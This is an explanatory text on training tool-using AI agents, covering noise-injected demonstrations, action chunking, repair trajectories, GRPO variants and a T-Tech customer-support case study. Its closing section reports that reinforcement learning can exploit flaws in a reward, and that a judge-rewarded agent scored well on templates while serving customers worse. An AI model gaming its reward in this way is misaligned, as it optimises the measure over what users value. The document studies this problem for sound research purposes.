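In *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), software adds random noise to the expert's chosen action before the robot carries it out. The expert then has to correct the result, so the demonstrations include recoveries. The recording keeps the action the expert chose, so the clone learns the correction without learning the disturbance. ALVINN's shifted images also taught recovery, but that method worked only because software could calculate the right steering.

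The noise should resemble the clone's own errors, which can't be measured until a clone exists, so DART works in rounds. It trains a first clone on a few demonstrations, measures how far the clone's actions differ from the expert's, and adds about that much noise to the next recordings. The developer can scale the noise up, because a clone usually makes larger errors when acting alone than on recorded states. For discrete actions such as tool calls, the software replaces the expert's action as often as the clone disagrees with it, so if they disagree at 2% of steps, it replaces 2% of the expert's actions.

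A bound explains why this helps. Count the clone's errors over a task of $T$ steps, once in the states of the noisy recordings and once in the states it reaches alone. The two averages differ by at most

$$T\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,P_{\text{noisy expert}}\big)},$$

where each $P$ is a distribution over whole trajectories. If the clone sometimes does something the expert never does, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no limit. Noise gives the clone's actions some probability in the recordings, which makes the divergence finite.

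Four people tested DART by teaching a robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, followed by 30 more under each recording method. Clones trained on ordinary recordings succeeded in 49% of attempts, and clones trained on recordings made with noise succeeded in 79%. With more noise, the success rate was 72%, perhaps because the task became too difficult for the people. In a simulated walking task with a humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during recording, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. DART is therefore safer to run than DAgger when failures can do serious damage.

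Laskey and colleagues point out that noise doesn't help if the clone can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) criticises another assumption, that each state has a single best action. In the shop, an annotator may look up an order by number where the clone would use the email address. DART would count this difference as an error and add more noise than the clone's real mistakes justify.

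### When chunks and noise prevent compounding

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a clone's errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, even with a good expert. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved that two common practices in robotics prevent this under different conditions.

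*Action chunking* means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without looking at the state in between. It works if the system is stable when left alone, so that the effects of any disturbance die away. A clone that reacts at every step can magnify each small deviation. During a chunk it doesn't react, and the deviation has time to shrink. As a simplified example, suppose a deviation shrinks by 10% per step, and the clone can magnify it at most tenfold each time it looks. Deviations then shrink overall if a chunk has $\ell$ steps and

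$$10\times0.9^{\ell}<1,$$

which requires 22 steps. With long enough chunks, the clone's error when acting alone is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states, however long the task is. The proof also assumes that the clone's planned actions would keep the system steady if the system behaved as the plan implies.

The clone gets this benefit only if it carries out the whole chunk; predicting many actions but using only the first doesn't help. On a difficult simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased success, while the number of predicted actions mattered much less. Robot arms suit the method because a low-level controller already steers them steadily towards each commanded position. Chunking badly hurt performance on a simulated running robot without such a controller.

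Thomas Zhang and colleagues analyse adding noise to the expert's actions in systems that are unstable when left alone. Their method is simpler than DART because it uses a fixed noise level, a single round of recording, and a mix of demonstrations with and without noise. If the expert can stabilise the system, and both the system and the policies respond smoothly to small changes, the squared error grows at most in proportion to $T$ instead of exponentially. A clone's errors enter the system through its actions, so noise added to the expert's actions pushes the system in the same directions as those errors. The directions in which errors grow fastest receive the largest disturbances, and therefore the most corrections from the expert.

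The training data must include undisturbed recordings because noise shifts the average path, and a clone trained only on disturbed runs would learn that shift. On two simulated robots, the method performed about as well as DAgger and DART without running the learner during data collection.

Neither theorem covers tool calls, because an order number can't be slightly wrong and the effect of a mistaken refund doesn't fade with time. With chunking, an agent would issue several calls without reading the results, so it couldn't respond to an error message. That might be acceptable for a batch of harmless lookups but not for refunds.

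The idea behind adding noise transfers better to tool use. In a practice copy of the shop, an annotator enters a refund of €18, and the recording software occasionally submits €180 instead. Training uses €18 as the correct action at that step, and the annotator's next calls show how to find and reverse the wrong refund. One recording therefore teaches the model both to avoid the mistake and to repair it. Random replacements would mostly be malformed calls, so the software should choose from mistakes the cloned model makes.

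### Demonstrations that include a failed call

Developers can also produce repairs without an annotator. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) describes a program that damages a correct trajectory and then mends it. Applied to the broken mug, the program would do the following:

1. Delete `look_up_order(4417)` and its result.
2. Remove the arguments from the refund call that followed.
3. Replace the refund's result with an error about missing arguments.
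4. Insert a short explanation of what went wrong, then the deleted lookup with its original result.
5. Restore the correct refund call and its result.

The clone should learn from steps 4 and 5 but not from the empty refund call. Developers therefore often mask the loss on the faulty action, as OpenCUA did with annotators' mistakes. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) does the same for an agent that searches long videos, whose training data include deliberate wrong turns. In contrast, *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) keeps some trajectories with execution errors and timeouts and trains on everything the model wrote. This is risky because, as Gumaan found, small models already tend to repeat a call that has just failed.

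In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) directly compared two training sets for agents that analyse satellite data with specialised tools. They fine-tuned two small models on 1,200 trajectories covering 12 tasks. One set contained only error-free expert trajectories. The other contained successful runs in which a 32-billion-parameter teacher made mistakes and recovered, and the researchers trained on this set with and without masking.

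| Training data | 4B model: accuracy | 4B model: interactions with errors | 8B model: accuracy | 8B model: interactions with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 45.8% | 19.3% | 53.1% |
| Error-free trajectories | 33.5% | 57.4% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| Mistakes and repairs, no masking | 37.5% | 36.9% | 44.9% | 23.7% |
| Mistakes and repairs, mistakes masked | 41.5% | 31.6% | 46.6% | 18.0% |

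Training on error-free demonstrations made both models more accurate but also more prone to errors. For the larger model, most of the further gain came from including repairs, and masking added only 1.7 points. For the smaller model, repairs and masking each added 4 points. The comparison with error-free data is less controlled than the masking comparison, because the two sets of trajectories came from different sources and probably also differed in variety.

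The teacher at first succeeded in only 23.5% of its runs. Ouyang and colleagues raised this to 69.3% by giving it hints that another run of the same model had drawn from earlier failures and the known solution. The report on the language model *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar use of failures. The developers trained a preliminary model to identify the decisions in unsuccessful runs that were likely to cause failure, and added examples of these decisions to the final training data.

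Repairs built around error messages don't address faults that produce no error message, which are harder for agents to notice. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) inserted faults into tools in 1,920 trials with six models. The agents treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so part of the 58.8% may be false alarms. Instructing the agents to check every result did not close the gap. The shop would therefore gain more from demonstrations in which an annotator catches an accepted refund of €180 than from more examples of the error "No such order".

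### Trying alternatives without a reward

Demonstrations don't show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model proposes several other actions at each state in a demonstration, and the environment runs each one and returns the next state. The method uses neither a reward signal nor an expert to judge the results. The researchers tested two ways of training the model on these results.

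The first, *implicit world modelling*, trains the model to predict what follows each action:

$$-\sum \log p_\theta(s'\mid s,a).$$

Here $s'$ is the state that action $a$ led to. Ordinary cloning on tool calls usually leaves tool results out of the loss, but this method trains on them. After this training, the model goes through ordinary cloning.

The second, *self-reflection*, prompts the model to explain why the expert's action was better, given the results of that action and of the alternatives. The model then trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action. For example, when shopping with a $20 limit, it might write that a red shirt fits the colour preference but costs $30.

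Kai Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with plain cloning on eight benchmarks, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Both methods beat cloning for every model on every benchmark. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. All figures are success rates except the score for search questions, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Benchmark | Cloning | World modelling | Self-reflection |
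|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Function calls over several turns (BFCLv3) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Customer service (Tau-Bench) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Search questions (SearchQA) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
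| Website tasks (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

In WebShop, the new methods outperformed cloning on the full set of demonstrations while using only an eighth of them. The model had to see the real consequences of alternative actions. When it wrote explanations of the expert's actions without trying alternatives, its success in WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. All methods used the same number of training updates, but the new ones also needed many extra actions in the environment. In ALFWorld, about 21,000 recorded steps became 189,000 examples.

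The method may teach avoidance more than recovery. Every alternative action starts from a state the expert visited, and the training data include only the state that follows. If the model refunds €180 instead of €18 in the shop, it learns to expect "Refund accepted" and perhaps why €18 was better, but no example shows how to get the money back. Self-reflection still assumes a near-optimal expert, because the model has to justify the expert's action whether or not it was the best. The researchers partly guarded against this in WebShop by using only demonstrations that finished in fewer than 15 steps.

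### Rewarding the outcome

Reinforcement learning can teach recovery without an example of it, because the model learns from the scores of its own attempts. A simple form of the update follows the gradient

$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right],$$

where $A(\tau)$, the *advantage*, is the reward of attempt $\tau$ minus the average reward. Cloning uses the same logarithm, but its trajectories come from the expert and each has a weight of 1. In reinforcement learning, the states come from the current policy. If the shop's clone starts making a new mistake, that mistake appears in its next training attempts, and attempts that repair it earn more than those that don't.

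Changhao Li and colleagues compared expert correction with GRPO, which usually divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of attempts. If two of eight attempts pass, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero.

This is the main reason to begin with a clone. A model that succeeds 1% of the time fails all eight attempts at 92% of tasks (treating attempts as independent and tasks as equally hard). For a clone that succeeds 47% of the time, the figure is 0.6%. Kai Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B from different starting points, with these success rates before and after:

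| Starting point | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Model without cloning | 0% → 0.8% | 25.0% → 83.6% |
| Clone | 47.3% → 80.5% | 80.5% → 93.8% |
| Clone with world modelling | 58.6% → 91.4% | 85.9% → 97.7% |

Without cloning first, the model learned almost nothing in WebShop, where it had never succeeded, but it improved greatly in ALFWorld, where it already succeeded in a quarter of attempts. The cloned model in WebShop had trained on only 1,571 human demonstrations, so the cloning stage does not need many demonstrations.

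Reports from 2026 differ on how much cloning should precede reinforcement learning. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates devices through their screens, trained first by fine-tuning, then by reinforcement learning on single steps, and finally by reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,200 trajectories before reinforcement learning. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues at the company T-Tech fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter customer-support agent on 8,178 runs by GPT-5.5, then found that they could do without this stage.

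Stoianov and colleagues' agent looks up customer records and company rules to answer questions about a referral programme. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, the agent answered 88.9% of requests in text, and 8.6% of its answers contained unsupported claims or broke rules. When they started from the clone, it answered 77.0% in text and 9.4% of its answers had these faults, though it addressed the customer's need slightly more often. They suspect that the clone had picked up the teacher's habits about when to answer, and that later training only partly changed them. Cloning seems most valuable when the starting model almost never succeeds, and that happens less often with recent models.

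A single score at the end also gives every action in a run the same credit. If the shop's agent refunds €180, reverses it and then refunds €18, a passing score reinforces the wrong refund as well as the correction. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the credit for erroneous turns and added rewards for progress, such as reading a tool's documentation and passing data correctly between steps. Training with only a score for the final outcome raised their 4-billion-parameter clone's accuracy from 41.5% to 58.5%. Adding both changes raised it to 65.9%, so most of the gain came from the outcome score.

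### Practising from failed calls

A low reward discourages a wrong call without showing what to do next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, turn each failure into a new exercise:

1. The model makes several attempts at the next call in a recorded conversation, and a program compares them with the correct call.
2. For a wrong call, another model writes an error message like one a tool might return. Calls in the wrong format get a standard message instead.
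3. The failed call and the message become part of the transcript.
4. The model makes several new attempts from there, and GRPO strengthens the better ones.

The method uses the newest failures first, so the exercises match the model's current weaknesses. With it, Qwen3-8B reached 46.75% overall accuracy on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, compared with 42.75% after ordinary GRPO and 28.75% before either kind of training. The method also raised the rate of eventual success after an error by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

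Extra computation doesn't explain the result, because with the same number of training updates, Fission-GRPO scored 46.75% and ordinary GRPO 41.75%. The content of the error messages mattered more than the additional attempts. Replacing the messages with a single generic one gave 44.00%, which is 2.75 points below the full method and 1.25 above the standard GRPO run (42.75%).

Those messages make the exercises easier than real work. The model that writes them is given the correct call, and Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues give "parameter status expects value OPEN" as an example of a message that doesn't reveal the answer. Human reviewers judged that 96% of a sample didn't reveal it, but this example names the required value. The simulator also reports an error for any wrong call, including ones that a real tool would accept. A shop's refund tool might process a mistaken €180 refund without returning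 an error, so this practice would not teach the agent to notice the mistake. The correct calls came from trajectories written by Claude Sonnet 4, so the method needs no expert during training but still depends on earlier demonstrations.

### When the reward misses the goal

Training with a reward removes the need for a near-optimal expert. The model can discover actions that no annotator took and abandon habits that all of them shared. But the developer has to assume that the reward captures what users want. Let $R$ be the average measured reward and $J$ the average of what users actually value. Training optimises for a high $R$, which doesn't guarantee a high $J$. A flawed expert misleads a clone only through the mistakes in the recordings, whereas reinforcement learning searches for any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that exploits errors in the reward.

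T-Tech's support agent shows how much the choice of reward matters. The company had thousands of replies from human operators, but about a quarter of the factual claims in them were not fully supported by the records the agent could see. Stoianov and colleagues therefore rewarded the agent for covering the operators' verified claims and for making only claims that its own lookups supported. When they rewarded coverage alone, 76.7% of the agent's answers contained unsupported claims or broke rules. When they rewarded support alone, that figure fell to 24.8%, but the agent met the customer's need in only 61.8% of cases, compared with 86.8% under the coverage reward.

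They also tried a reward for answering like a good operator. A judge model compared each answer with a template for that kind of request, looking at the order of points, level of detail and tone. The reward also covered factual support, rules and the customer's need. The resulting agent looked better in a test against the templates, where it won 74.2% of non-tied comparisons with the agent that T-Tech eventually deployed. The judge's preferences had matched human reviewers' reasonably well on 1,500 pairs of answers.

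A nine-day trial with real customers gave the opposite result. T-Tech randomly assigned about 3,800 customers to each agent.

| Agent | Conversations closed without a human | Change in operator time per customer | Critical errors in reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scripted bot | 63.3% | 0% | Not reported |
| Clone of GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, operator-style reward | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
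| Reinforcement learning, final reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

The agent with the operator-style reward saved less than half as much operator time as the plain clone. On this measure, optimising a reward that poorly matched the goal was worse than imitating an imperfect teacher. The final reward differed from the earlier one in style and also penalised unsupported claims more heavily, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the templates. It does show that optimising a reward can improve the quality it measures while the service gets worse, even when the reward agrees with human preferences between answers.

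Closing a conversation without a human is also an imperfect measure, because a customer may give up. T-Tech therefore also counted customers who came back within 48 hours. In a later, larger test, their share fell from 34.1% with the scripted bot to 28.9% with the final agent, which suggests the agent resolved more problems.

The final reward still depended on people. Support specialists reviewed 674 of the agent's answers, and the developers turned their recurring complaints into ten automatic checks, such as whether the agent had confused the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. These checks and a penalty for missing the customer's need replaced a general score for following the rules. The agent met the customer's need in 70.5% of cases, up from 60.5%, and the share of faulty answers fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. T-Tech no longer needed demonstrations from its operators,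 but it still needed specialists to identify the agent's mistakes.
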